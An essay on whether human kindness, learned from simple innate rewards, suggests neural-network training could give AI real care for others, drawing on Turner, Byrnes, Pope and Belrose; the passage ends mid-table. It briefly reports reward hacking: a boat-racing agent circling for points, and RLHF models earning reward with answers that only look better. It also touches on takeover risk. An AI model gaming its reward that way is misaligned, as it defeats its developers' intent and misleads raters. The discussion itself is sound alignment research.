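# Human social instincts as evidence that simple rewards can teach an AI to care about others

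## Rewards, learned values, and how brains and neural networks are trained

Most people grow up caring about the wellbeing of their friends and relatives for its own sake, and not only for what they get in return. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, treat this as evidence about AI. Brains learn partly from inborn signals of pleasure and pain. If fairly simple signals of that kind regularly produce concern for others, simple training signals might do the same in an artificial neural network.

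A woman can come to care about her friend Anna even though her genome, which was fixed long before they met, cannot contain the concept "my friend Anna". In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that timing is not the only obstacle. A person's concepts probably form in the cortex through learning, and the cells that end up encoding a given concept are not in a predictable place. Genes can wire a detector for cute faces to the output cells of the retina, whose position they do fix, and that detector can then trigger pleasure. But they cannot wire a detector to the thought of one's family. Turner compared this to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the programmer cannot write code that reads the number of trees off the network, because nobody yet knows which parts of it will represent trees.

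Turner considered whether everyone's concept of a person might settle in roughly the same spot in the brain, so that an inborn circuit could check that spot. But the brains of people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would check the wrong place in them. Turner's personal estimate was about a 3 percent chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events. One commenter objected that learned concepts become linked to older bodily circuits because the cortex learns in part to predict what those circuits will do. The commenter's example was that merely thinking of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the chemistry of fear. Turner replied that he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence in such access for abstract concepts. On either view, the link between Anna and any inborn feeling has to form during life.

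### Reward and what it teaches

The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes its basic parts. An agent finds itself in some state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number. The reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*), is the rule that assigns this number to action *a* in state *s*. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. The policy usually starts out random, and learning adjusts it to raise the expected total of future rewards, often giving less weight to later ones. More loosely, and for animals as well as programs, a reward function is the rule that scores what a learner does or experiences and so drives its learning.

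An innate reward is a reward signal that the genome builds in, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. A learned value is something a learner has come to pursue or avoid through training. It is distinct from the reward used in that training.

A man's taste for a particular restaurant shows the difference between innate rewards and learned values. He was hungry when he first visited a noodle shop near his office, and the meal was fatty, salty and filling. His innate rewards responded to the taste and the calories, but nothing in them is specific to noodle shops. A year later he wants to eat at that shop in particular, and walks past two others that would feed him just as well. He recommends the shop to colleagues and is sorry when it closes for the summer. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a similar example of eating pizza with friends. The first bite releases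 reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which is called credit assignment. Those thoughts might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", but they need not include any thought about reward.

Animal experiments can separate the reward from the learned value more cleanly than the restaurant example can. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes a method in which animals drink a flavoured liquid that has no nutrients while researchers infuse nutrients straight into their stomachs. The animals come to prefer whichever flavour accompanied the nutrients, even a bitter or sour one that they innately dislike, and the preference does not readily fade once the nutrients stop. The mouse study *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* used no nutrients at all. The experimenters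 offered mice two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, and noted which one each mouse ate less of. On four consecutive days, they stimulated the mouse's hunger neurons for 30 minutes before giving it the less-liked gel, and ran a mock stimulation before giving it the other. When the mice could later choose between the gels, their preference had reversed, which shows that an inborn signal can teach an animal to want a flavour its genes don't specify.

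The separation is less complete in people than these cases suggest. Turner concedes that most people about to eat pizza would probably choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. People seem to want some of the reward as well as the things they have learned to want because of it.

Rewards can also go wrong by scoring something other than what their designer intended. Christian recounts how Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a program in 2016 to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for in-game points, expecting that points would go with good racing. The boat instead left the course for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Children find the same kind of loophole. When the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she emptied the dustpan onto the floor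 so that she could sweep them up again. Points and praise of this sort are crude rewards because they can be specified briefly and respond to rough cues that a learner can fake. The boat went wrong because its rule scored the wrong thing. This differs from the case of the man at the noodle shop, whose rule works well enough for getting fed but who has come to want something that isn't in the rule.

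### Evolution and the single lifetime

Natural selection and learning both shape what a person wants, but discussions of AI often conflate them. Natural selection acts on genomes over many generations, making variants that help their carriers leave descendants more common. Learning changes the connections between cells in one person's brain during their life, and these changes are not passed on genetically.

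The innate rewards connect the two. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, but a reward for survival or reproduction itself would arrive too late to teach an animal anything, as an essay on the brain and AI in the magazine Asterisk points out, because the animal would already be dead or have failed to mate. Evolution instead produced intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding. Genes also could not attach a good feeling directly to the idea of having many descendants. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, notes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent that idea, and that some people never form it.

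The argument from human kindness concerns learning within a lifetime. It compares innate rewards to the reward function that a programmer writes, and growing up to the training run. Evolution corresponds to the programmer, or more exactly to the long search that settled on this reward function and learning machinery. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures who use contraception, which people sometimes raise as an objection. Turner uses a version of this observation to show that selecting for a quantity need not produce agents who pursue it. The observation is fair, but it concerns selection and does not settle what a given innate reward teaches the brain that receives it.

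### The learning part and the steering part of the brain

Byrnes has proposed that inborn rewards and the inherited machinery that learns from them occupy different parts of the brain. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of his series on brain-like AI, he assigns more than 90 percent of the brain's volume to a learning part. This part includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum (regions deep in the forebrain that help select actions). He assigns the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, to an inborn steering part.

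Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to mean that the learning part's signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through experience. He does not mean a blank slate, since the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different areas learn, but not the content. The steering part works from birth. It runs inborn routines, such as goosebumps in the cold, or the circuit in a mouse's brainstem that makes the animal run when a dark shape expands overhead. It also sends the learning part its rewards and other teaching signals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified illustration, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because their steering parts reward different things.

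The steering part has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects simple patterns of shape and motion without using the visual cortex. It has no access to learned ideas such as debt or popularity unless some further mechanism connects it to them, so the puzzle about Anna also applies to the brain's anatomy.

Several lines of evidence support the division, but none is decisive. Some developmental researchers think the cortex does not yet control newborns' movements, as we would expect if it still has to learn. But Byrnes warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. For example, researchers have disputed for decades whether babies really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. He also notes that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, which is easier to explain if one general learning method handles vision, language or planning depending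 on its inputs. Chen and Macosko's *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review article not yet peer reviewed, uses atlases of the whole mouse brain to compare cell types across regions. It found the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep regions, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat largely the same types in great numbers. Chen and Macosko interpret the first group as many special-purpose circuits and the second as a scaled-up general learner. The counts fit that interpretation well, but they do not show what the cells compute.

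Their review also complicates the idea that human rewards are simple. Turner inferred that inborn circuitry must be simple compared with, say, a detector of high status, because the genome has no access to concepts. Chen and Macosko accept the same split but describe the steering part as an elaborate reward function with a long list of drives, including compassion and social bonding. The two views are compatible, since each drive on the list could be simple, but they support different conclusions about how much of human kindness the genome has already prepared.

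Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and Byrnes expects that most of them would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, the genome may specify much more of human social life than we would expect by analogy with neural networks. Byrnes lists some computational neuroscientists who agree with him, including Randall O'Reilly, but says he is unsure whether his view is mainstream because few neuroscientists frame the question this way. He revised his account in 2024, moving a region called the pallidum out of the part of the brain he thinks learns from scratch.

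Byrnes's theory may also remind readers who know some neuroscience of the discredited "triune brain" theory, which held that the mammalian brain grew on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes admits the resemblance but answers that both parts of the brain in his theory are ancient, with forerunners in the earliest vertebrates. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

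### How developers train a language model

An artificial neural network is a large calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are random and so is the output. Gradient descent is the usual method for improving them. The training program runs the network on an example and measures its error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for each weight *w*, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

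*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a text reads "she poured the tea into the cup", and the network, given everything before the last word, assigned "cup" a probability of 5 percent. One step makes "cup" slightly more probable there and in similar contexts. After a vast number of steps, the network writes fluent prose, although nobody has decided what any particular weight should represent. When training uses a reward instead of an error, the steps adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

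Whether brains do anything equivalent is an open question. Byrnes notes that the standard way of computing these adjustments through many layers does not work unmodified in biological neurons, and researchers have proposed many substitutes.

*2025 LLM Year in Review*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), describes the standard training recipe at the start of 2025 as pretraining, followed by supervised finetuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Pretraining teaches the network to predict human text, as in the tea example, and involves no reward. Its nearest counterpart in the brain is the predictive learning that, in Byrnes's account, the cortex uses to build its picture of the world. Supervised finetuning continues this prediction training on examples of good answers, which makes the network more like an assistant.

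RLHF then adds a reward. Christian traces the method to a 2017 collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI, whose researchers wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They could not write a formula for a backflip or easily demonstrate one with a joystick, but anyone can recognise one. So a person watched two short clips at a time and chose the one that looked closer to a backflip. After about an hour and a few hundred comparisons, the robot was landing its backflips. For language models, crowd-workers compare two answers or two summaries. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any output, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. The reward in RLHF is therefore a prediction of what people will prefer, and a model can raise it by giving better answers or answers that merely look better to the raters.

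During 2025 developers added another major stage of training, in which the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check. The model is rewarded for a correct answer or a working program, not for a person's approval. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), gave math and code puzzles as examples and wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. Raschka (2025) reported in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that nearly every major developer had released a model of this type by the end of that year, and that pretraining was still the foundation for all of them.

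### Which values training leaves behind

A developer chooses the data and the rewards, but the central question of alignment is which values the system learns from them. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, which was mostly about rubbish and bins. On his account, the robot therefore comes to value tidying up. It may understand that the button produces reward without wanting to seize it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. More generally, training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is always the only red object, you cannot tell from the rewards alone whether an agent wants the goal or wants red things.

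How far this holds is disputed. The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make the agent pursue reward itself. Turner later limited his essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. He thinks the main lessons carry over to planners, but expects the choice of method to affect which values the agent learns. He also wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. These limits matter for comparing people with AI systems. Byrnes thinks the brain plans with a model of the world, and today's language models all begin with pretraining, so the essay's main analysis covers neither brains nor language models directly.

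A language model whose answers were rated highly in training may have come to value the user's welfare, the raters' approval, the appearance of a careful answer, or some mixture that varies with the setting. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because any of them could have earned similar scores in training.

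## The argument, premise by premise

Training scores alone cannot show which values a learner has acquired, so some alignment researchers have turned to human learners, whose values are already partly known. Turner and fellow alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued for this approach in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (July 2022). Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, drew a more ambitious conclusion in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), which she and Pope developed in *AI is easy to control* at the end of that year.

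### From diamonds to kindness

Turner and Pope's essay discusses a practice problem in alignment, which is how to build an AI that wants to make as many diamonds as possible. This looked like a simpler version of getting an AI to care about human welfare, because diamonds are easier to define. Earlier work started with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, and looked for ways to write diamonds into its goals. Turner and Pope objected that there was little evidence for starting there. Some people do want real diamonds, however, and their genes and experiences must have led them to it somehow. A researcher who knew how would know at least one way in which a mind comes to value something in the outside world.

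The same reasoning applies to kindness. Pope habitually asked how people get past whichever alignment problem he was worrying about, and Turner, who wrote the essay, picked up the habit from him. Turner said he had previously regarded people as complicated hacks who offered little evidence about alignment. He came to think that the usual explanations, such as "People are kind because evolution selected for kindness", stop too early because they leave out how any particular brain becomes kind. He wanted an explanation that named the reward circuits, the childhood experiences that set them off and the habits of thought those circuits strengthened, though he admitted he could fill in only parts of it.

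In the discussion that followed, Pope compared the project to early aviation. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger machines, and the Wright brothers could study birds without re-evolving them. He also offered a rough calculation. Picking the best of *n* candidates applies log₂ *n* bits of selection, so finding the kindest person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits. If so little selection makes such a large difference, he argued, there is probably room to strengthen whatever produces human kindness. But the calculation measures how hard it is to find an unusually kind person, which may be much easier than building one. The argument also depends on whoever seems kindest in ordinary life still being kindest with far more power.

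One reader compared the essay's title to saying that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy, which is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to tap it. A defender replied that people had tried hard to harness nuclear energy, whereas almost nobody had tried to learn about alignment from how human values form. At this stage the argument was a reason to do research, and Turner and Pope did not claim that the research would be easy.

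Belrose made a stronger claim in an essay that mainly argued against governments halting AI development, partly on the grounds that alignment was going well. In one passage she pointed out that almost every animal with a brain has an innate reward system, which changes the brain's wiring directly as the animal learns. In people, she wrote, this system reliably produces empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge on those who harm us. The reward signals responsible must be easy to trick and simple enough for the genome to encode. She took this to suggest that similarly simple reward functions could align AI of at least human level. She added that developers already use learned reward functions far too sophisticated to fit in the genome, so they may be ahead of the brain here.

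In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose used the human comparison to support an estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1 percent. They also argued that a society's values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in it understands them and children learn them within a few years. One of the two later explained in a comment that they expected a network to adopt human values before it became capable of destroying civilisation.

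In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay in advance if future AI turns out to work differently from today's language models. Belrose, speaking only for herself, denied that the argument depended on future AI resembling those models. Byrnes had in mind systems that keep learning while in use, as brains do. She replied that such learning is less stable, but that the instability would damage a system's abilities as well as its alignment, so developers would have to deal with it anyway. She therefore applied the argument more widely than she had before the criticism. She also added a note to her essay on the pause, which didn't change her argument about rewards. It explained that she would oppose a global halt even if it could work, because enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

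### The argument in five steps

The argument concerns care, which means wanting another's good for its own sake and not only for what it brings in return. Care is robust if it persists in situations unlike those of training, including situations in which the learner has much greater ability and power. With those definitions, the steps are:

1. Nearly all adults care about some other people and about fairness.
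2. The innate reward behind this is crude.
3. That reward, acting through learning within a lifetime, produces the care.
4. Training a neural network by gradient descent resembles this process or improves on it.
5. So such training could give an AI robust care for others.

The opening premise is about motives, so it is harder to establish than a claim about behaviour. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may care about her customers, or may only want them to come back. Either way, her behaviour is prosocial, meaning that it benefits others or upholds fair dealing. Belrose herself wrote that most people are reasonably prosocial but many are selfish when they can get away with it.

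Premise 2 combines two claims by calling the reward crude, that it is short to specify and that it is easy to fake. Belrose inferred both from the reward having to fit in the genome, but a limit on length supports only the first. For example, a rule that rewards a chess program for checkmate is extremely short, but the program cannot fake a checkmate within the game. The two claims also matter for different reasons. If the reward behind human kindness is short, a developer can hope to write something like it. If it is easy to fake and people become kind anyway, developers need not despair that their own rewards are easy to fake.

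Byrnes accepts that human innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network. He guesses that the part relevant to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. But nobody knows what those lines are, so he questioned why their simplicity should comfort anyone. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he later proposed that much of human morality depends on one innate reward, which he calls Approval Reward. It responds to what other people feel when they think about the person who has it.

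Premise 3 is that the innate reward produces the care. Pope and Belrose wrote that parents and teachers have only clumsy tools, such as role models, rewards and punishments, and that these work strikingly well. Byrnes thought this passage mixed up two explanations. Children might become kind because they have inborn drives to fit in and to care about others, or because adults mould them. He leaned towards the inborn drives, and thought that crediting adults with children's kindness was almost as absurd as crediting them with children's four-chambered hearts. He allowed that adults can do great damage, for example by isolating a child from all human contact.

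The disagreement affects what a developer should copy. If people care about others mainly because of their drives, the developer needs to find out what those drives are. If they care mainly because of their upbringing, the developer is in the position of a parent, and the rewards that matter include years of praise and correction from people who already care about the child. If people behave well mostly because others would punish them for behaving badly, drives and upbringing may have produced much less care than they seem to have.

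Premise 4 could rest on either "resembles" or "improves on", which are different claims. Belrose wrote that for AI systems "we are the innate reward system". When Byrnes could not see what this meant, Belrose explained that developers directly update the network's circuitry, much as the reward system updates the brain's. This is a similarity in how learning happens, and the things rewarded could still differ. Byrnes argued that in RLHF they do, because the reward model approximates adults' preferences rather than the innate drives that helped to form them. In his example, the innate drive behind laughter probably involves certain hormone levels and little-studied signals in the hypothalamus, whereas a reward model captures something closer to an adult's sense of humour.

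Belrose could answer that adult preferences are the better thing to reward, and that developers can also read and edit a network's internals. That would support the claim that AI training improves on the human process. But the more these improvements make AI training differ from childhood, the less evidence the human record provides about its results. The argument that better tools must do at least as well as the brain's holds only if none of the differences makes things worse.

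### How much the argument could prove

The "could" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It might mean only that it is possible to train an AI to care about others. It might also mean that developers would probably succeed if they tried, or even that ordinary training produces care without anyone aiming for it. Each reading needs a different version of the premises.

| Premise | Possible | Likely if developers try | Happens by default |
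|---|---|---|---|
| Adults care about others | Some adults do | Nearly all do, despite different upbringings | Nearly all do, despite different upbringings |
| The innate reward is crude | Not needed | Developers can find or replace it, and small mistakes do little harm | Even rewards chosen for other purposes would work |
| The reward produces the care | Sometimes | Reliably | Reliably, with nobody guiding the process |
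| AI training resembles or improves on this | Some network could learn in a similar way | The methods developers have are at least as good | The training that companies do anyway is close enough |

A single caring person is enough to show that a learning process can produce care. This would be true even if most people were selfish, or if the reward behind kindness were long and complicated. The argument in Turner and Pope's essay depends on little more than this possibility. A vegan commenter extended their point to differences in power, arguing that some people care about animals far weaker than themselves, so such minds can exist, and researchers should find out how they come about.

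To expect success, a developer needs to know how often the process fails. If a fifth of children did not become caring adults, the success of the others would not be enough, since the developer may get few chances to correct a powerful AI. The developer also needs a suitable reward, and Byrnes's complaint that nobody knows the human reward weakens the argument most here. Pope and Belrose could reply that existing reward models work well enough without copying human drives. Byrnes said he might even agree, but that the case should then rest directly on how well those models capture adult preferences. The main evidence would come from AI systems, and human childhood would add little.

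Developers would also have to try to build AI that cares about others, and Byrnes expects that some will not, even if the technical problem proves easy. Someone who wants to get rich or win a war may build an AI that strongly wants the same thing, and others will want AI to be as independent as possible. Byrnes would still consider a catastrophic takeover likely.

Human kindness gives the least support to the idea that care arises by default. Most children come to care about someone without their parents choosing their innate rewards, but natural selection had been shaping those rewards in social animals for a very long time. If Byrnes is right that squirrels and people learn to want different things because their brains reward different things, then care depends on particular rewards and does not come from reward learning in general. Pretraining on human text offers a better argument for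 expecting today's training to produce care without special effort, and that argument does not depend on how children acquire their values.

### Greater ability and power

All three conclusions are harder to reach for robust care. The first four steps describe how people come to care about others, but not what happens when a learner becomes far more capable and powerful than those it cares about. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that care produced in training survives large gains in ability and power. Belrose instead uses "robustness" to mean an AI's resistance to users who try to manipulate it, and she points out that even the best people can be manipulated. An AI could lack that resistance and still care about people.

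Belrose applied her conclusion from human rewards only to AI of "at least" human level. Her optimism about more powerful systems depended on gradual progress. If each AI is only modestly more capable than the last, researchers can notice and correct problems, with help from earlier systems they have already tested. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability.

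In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose added that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful. They also expected each generation of controllable systems to help control the next. In the discussion of *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critic replied that their examples showed networks judging moral questions well, which is different from caring about the answer. An AI that does not already care has no moral reason to want help staying moral. Whatever their merits, Pope and Belrose's arguments are about how AI development will go, and the facts about human childhood do not support them.

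### The anthropologist 100,000 years ago

Belrose's essay contains one piece of human evidence about whether values last. She imagined an anthropologist looking at humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed some fairly universal tendencies, such as empathy, parenting instinct and revenge, but would not have said that these people were aligned to evolution or trying to have as many babies as possible. Belrose wrote that the anthropologist might have predicted, correctly, that these tendencies would persist across time and cultural change because ingrained reward systems produce them.

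She was answering people who cite evolution as a warning about AI. She and Pope both rely on Pope's earlier essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which distinguishes natural selection from learning within a lifetime. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. An observer who assumed that people want what natural selection favours would have been badly wrong, and would have done much better by looking at what people find rewarding. One commenter estimated that a typical man could increase his number of offspring by more than 10,000 percent by donating sperm, yet almost no men do.

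Human abilities have grown enormously since the anthropologist's time, with farming, cities and nuclear weapons. One participant in a related discussion found it encouraging for AI that human niceness survived this growth. But the gains went mostly to societies, and most individuals still dealt with others about as powerful as themselves. Each generation also learned its values afresh, from much the same innate rewards. The history therefore suggests that those rewards produce similar values in very different surroundings, but it doesn't show that a single mind would keep its values while becoming far more powerful than everyone around it, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

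The anthropologist's list also includes revenge. Revenge is related to fairness, since someone who minds being cheated may want the cheat to suffer, but it is not a form of care for the cheat. If the human reward system produces revenge as dependably as empathy, a developer who copied the system faithfully should expect an AI that is vengeful as well as kind. This is consistent with Belrose's claim that the values were predictable, but it shows that a predictable value can be dangerous. A developer would want to copy empathy and leave out revenge, but researchers would first have to find the rewards behind each and learn whether they can be separated.

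The thought experiment also has two versions. Belrose's anthropologist watches how people behave and expects them to go on in the same way. In the comments on *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, the post's author imagined an anthropologist who had somehow understood the innate reward system and worked out people's values from it. The author has since withdrawn their endorsement of that version of the post. Developers need to be able to predict values from rewards, because they have to choose a reward before they can see what values it produces. Belrose expected an AI's values to be the obvious ones, which a psychologist would attribute to it from its behaviour during training. But behaviour in training can fit more than one value, as with the agent whose goal was always the only red object.

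### Whether the argument is circular

A critic in the same discussion thought the comparison was circular. We infer both what the human reward system "aims for" and what values people end up with from how people behave, so the two are bound to match. The critic compared this to a magician who asks someone to pick a card, looks at it, and announces that it was the card he wanted them to pick. There is no trick to explain, because he never named the card beforehand.

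According to the critic, optimists would find a way to count almost any human trait as a success. They would take empathy, which is common and good, as evidence that the process works, and the rarity of psychopathy as evidence that it mostly works. They would excuse the rarity of boundless compassion on the grounds that nobody was aiming for it, and conclude that selfishness and rudeness must be part of normal human values because they are common. Drug addiction looks like a clear case of people tricking their own rewards, but optimists can set it aside as unusual because most people are not addicts.

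The post's author replied that their claim was about the inside of the brain as well as behaviour. They thought weak genetic tendencies, innate rewards and a learning rule somewhat like gradient descent together instil the values, and said that evidence against this mechanism would refute their claim. The critic was not satisfied, and seems right on this point, because explaining how a process produces kindness does not show that kindness was its target.

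Still, Turner and Pope's version of the argument doesn't need a target. Care means wanting another's good for its own sake. That definition doesn't depend on what the average person wants, so it could have turned out that hardly anyone cares about others. The critic also accepted that people might have varied more than they do, or needed more outside pressure to behave well, but denied that this had any bearing on alignment. It seems to have some, because if children with very different upbringings nearly all come to care about someone, the process works despite a good deal of variation. That would matter to a developer who cannot control every detail of training.

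The anthropologist example gives a more direct reply. The claim that these values last is not true by definition, because a prediction made 100,000 years in advance could have failed. Parents in cities might have lost interest in their children, or empathy might have disappeared as people came to live among strangers. Neither happened. But nobody made the prediction, which weakens the reply. Belrose drew up the list already knowing which tendencies had lasted, and a real observer might have included others that later died out. And if the anthropologist only watched behaviour, the successful prediction shows that people went on behaving in similar ways, not that anyone could have chosen a value in advance and found a reward to instil it.

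The critic suggested looking instead at how people behave when they can do as they like and nobody can impose serious consequences on them, which would help to separate care from good behaviour that depends on outside pressure. Records of such situations are rare, partly because being recorded is itself a possible consequence, but the critic doubted that people are reliably kind in them.

To show that a reward can instil a chosen value, someone has to name the value first, apply the reward and then check the result. The experimenters who reversed mice's preference between two flavoured gels did this, because they identified each mouse's less-liked flavour beforehand. Their result isn't circular, but a preference for a gel flavour is much simpler to instil than care for another person.

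## How widely people care about friends, family and fairness

The argument from human kindness begins with the claim that nearly all adults care about some other people and about fairness. The evidence differs for family, friends and fairness. Anthropologists have recorded what societies praise and condemn, linguists have filmed people helping one another at home, and economists have given strangers money to divide. Most of this research documents rules or behaviour, but the claim is about motives.

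### Family and friends

The broadest evidence concerns moral rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographies from 60 societies in six regions of the world. Ethnographies are anthropologists' accounts of communities they have lived in. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of records and at least one ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They found 3,460 paragraphs on morality, and coders noted whether each one presented any of seven kinds of cooperation as good or bad. These kinds included helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and dividing disputed resources.

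Curry and colleagues found 962 moral judgements, of which 961 favoured cooperation. The exception concerned the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who could admire open stealing as a show of dominance. Even so, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respecting property as good. Helping relatives counted as good in 47 of the 60 societies and helping one's group in 44. None of the other societies condemned either; their records didn't mention the matter clearly enough. Societies with longer records tended to yield more of the seven rules. The study gives no separate figure for friends because it counted friendship as part of helping one's group, along with alliances, local customs and going to war.

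This is good evidence that no society in the sample considers it wrong to help one's family. It is weaker evidence of how people feel, because the coders recorded only whether a rule was present, not how strongly people held it or whether they followed it. "Helping family" included avenging a relative's death and taking a relative's side in a quarrel, as well as looking after a frail relative. According to one of the ethnographies, the Amhara of Ethiopia regard neglect of kin as shameful and a sign of an evil character. A rule like that gives a man a reason to support his mother whether or not he cares about her. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that it doesn't explain the psychology behind these judgements, or which parts are innate and which learned. He also mentioned utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, so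 a society can have a rule that some of its members reject.

The best cross-cultural record of behaviour comes from video of everyday life in places such as kitchens and yards. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed about 41 hours of video of 363 people with their relatives, friends or neighbours. The people spoke eight languages, including Lao, Polish, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The team found 1,100 moments, or about one every 2.3 minutes, when one adult asked another for immediate help or visibly needed it, for example to reach a light switch.

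In the 950 cases that ended in a clear response, the other person helped 752 times, declined 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. People who declined usually gave a reason, and only six refusals were a bare "no". The pattern was much the same in all eight languages, except that Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often. One member of the team suspects they do this to cope with persistent demands.

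Relatives were no more likely to help than friends and neighbours. This is surprising, because evolutionary theory predicts that people will favour those who share their genes, and Rossi and colleagues cite other fieldwork in which relatives did share more food and other resources. The likely reason is that passing a knife takes so little effort that mild goodwill or habit is enough to make someone do it. We therefore can't tell from such small requests whether people care more about relatives than about friends and neighbours.

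### Dividing ten dollars

Economists study fairness with simple games played for real money. Suppose an experimenter gives Ruth $10 to share with Daniel, a stranger who will never learn who she is. In the ultimatum game, Ruth offers Daniel part of the money and he accepts or rejects the offer. If she offers $4 and he accepts, he gets $4 and she keeps $6. If he rejects it, both get nothing. If both wanted only money, and each expected the same of the other, Daniel would accept a single cent and Ruth would offer no more than that. In the dictator game, Ruth alone decides how much to give Daniel, so if she wanted only money she would keep all $10.

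*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarizes earlier experiments with university students. In the ultimatum game, students most often offer half, and the average offer is between 40 and 45 percent, or $4 to $4.50 out of $10. Responders reject an offer of $2 about half the time. In the dictator game, the average gift falls to between $2 and $3, and students most often give nothing.

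The rejections make it hard to tell whether Ruth's offer is generous. Suppose that Daniel would turn down $2 half the time but would always accept $5. Her average earnings from each offer are then:

Offer $2: ½ × $8 + ½ × $0 = $4

Offer $5: $5

An entirely selfish Ruth would offer the even split if she knew this. Daniel's rejection is harder to explain by self-interest, since he gives up $2 in a game he will not play again. Some Americans have given up more, rejecting offers of about $80 out of $400. People who reject such offers clearly mind unfair treatment, but they are the ones being treated unfairly, and their rejection leaves the other player worse off.

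Henrich and colleagues ran the games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, nomadic herders and slash-and-burn farmers. The players were anonymous to each other and the sums were substantial. In every society, play differed from what the selfish model predicts. That model assumes that people maximise their own money and expect everyone else to do the same. But in the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer who fears rejection would also offer more than the model predicts, so this result does not show that people in every society want to be fair.

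Behaviour also varied far more between these societies than it had between groups of students in different countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier summary of the same project, adds that the model of people as purely selfish failed in more ways than it had in previous experiments. People tended to be more prosocial in the games if their society traded more in markets or if its daily work benefited more from cooperation. Differences in age, sex or wealth within a society did not consistently explain how people played. In many societies, people played much as they dealt with each other in everyday life. If an innate reward contributes to fairness towards strangers, experience still seems to strongly influence what people consider fair.

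Curry and colleagues found praise for fair division in only 9 of their 60 societies, but that figure is a poor guide to how many societies value fairness, because they counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. They left out general praise for sharing, which was plentiful, because they often could not tell whether the sharing was with relatives, friends or anyone at all. An independent coder who included it initially marked 148 passages that the other two coders had not.

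### Getting less and getting more

People can object to an unequal division because they got less than someone else or because they got more. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested these objections separately in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15, in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each pair sat on opposite sides of an apparatus that held small food treats. An experimenter divided the treats, and one child, the decider, accepted or rejected the division for both.

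| Division | If the decider accepts | If the decider rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 treat each | Nothing for either |
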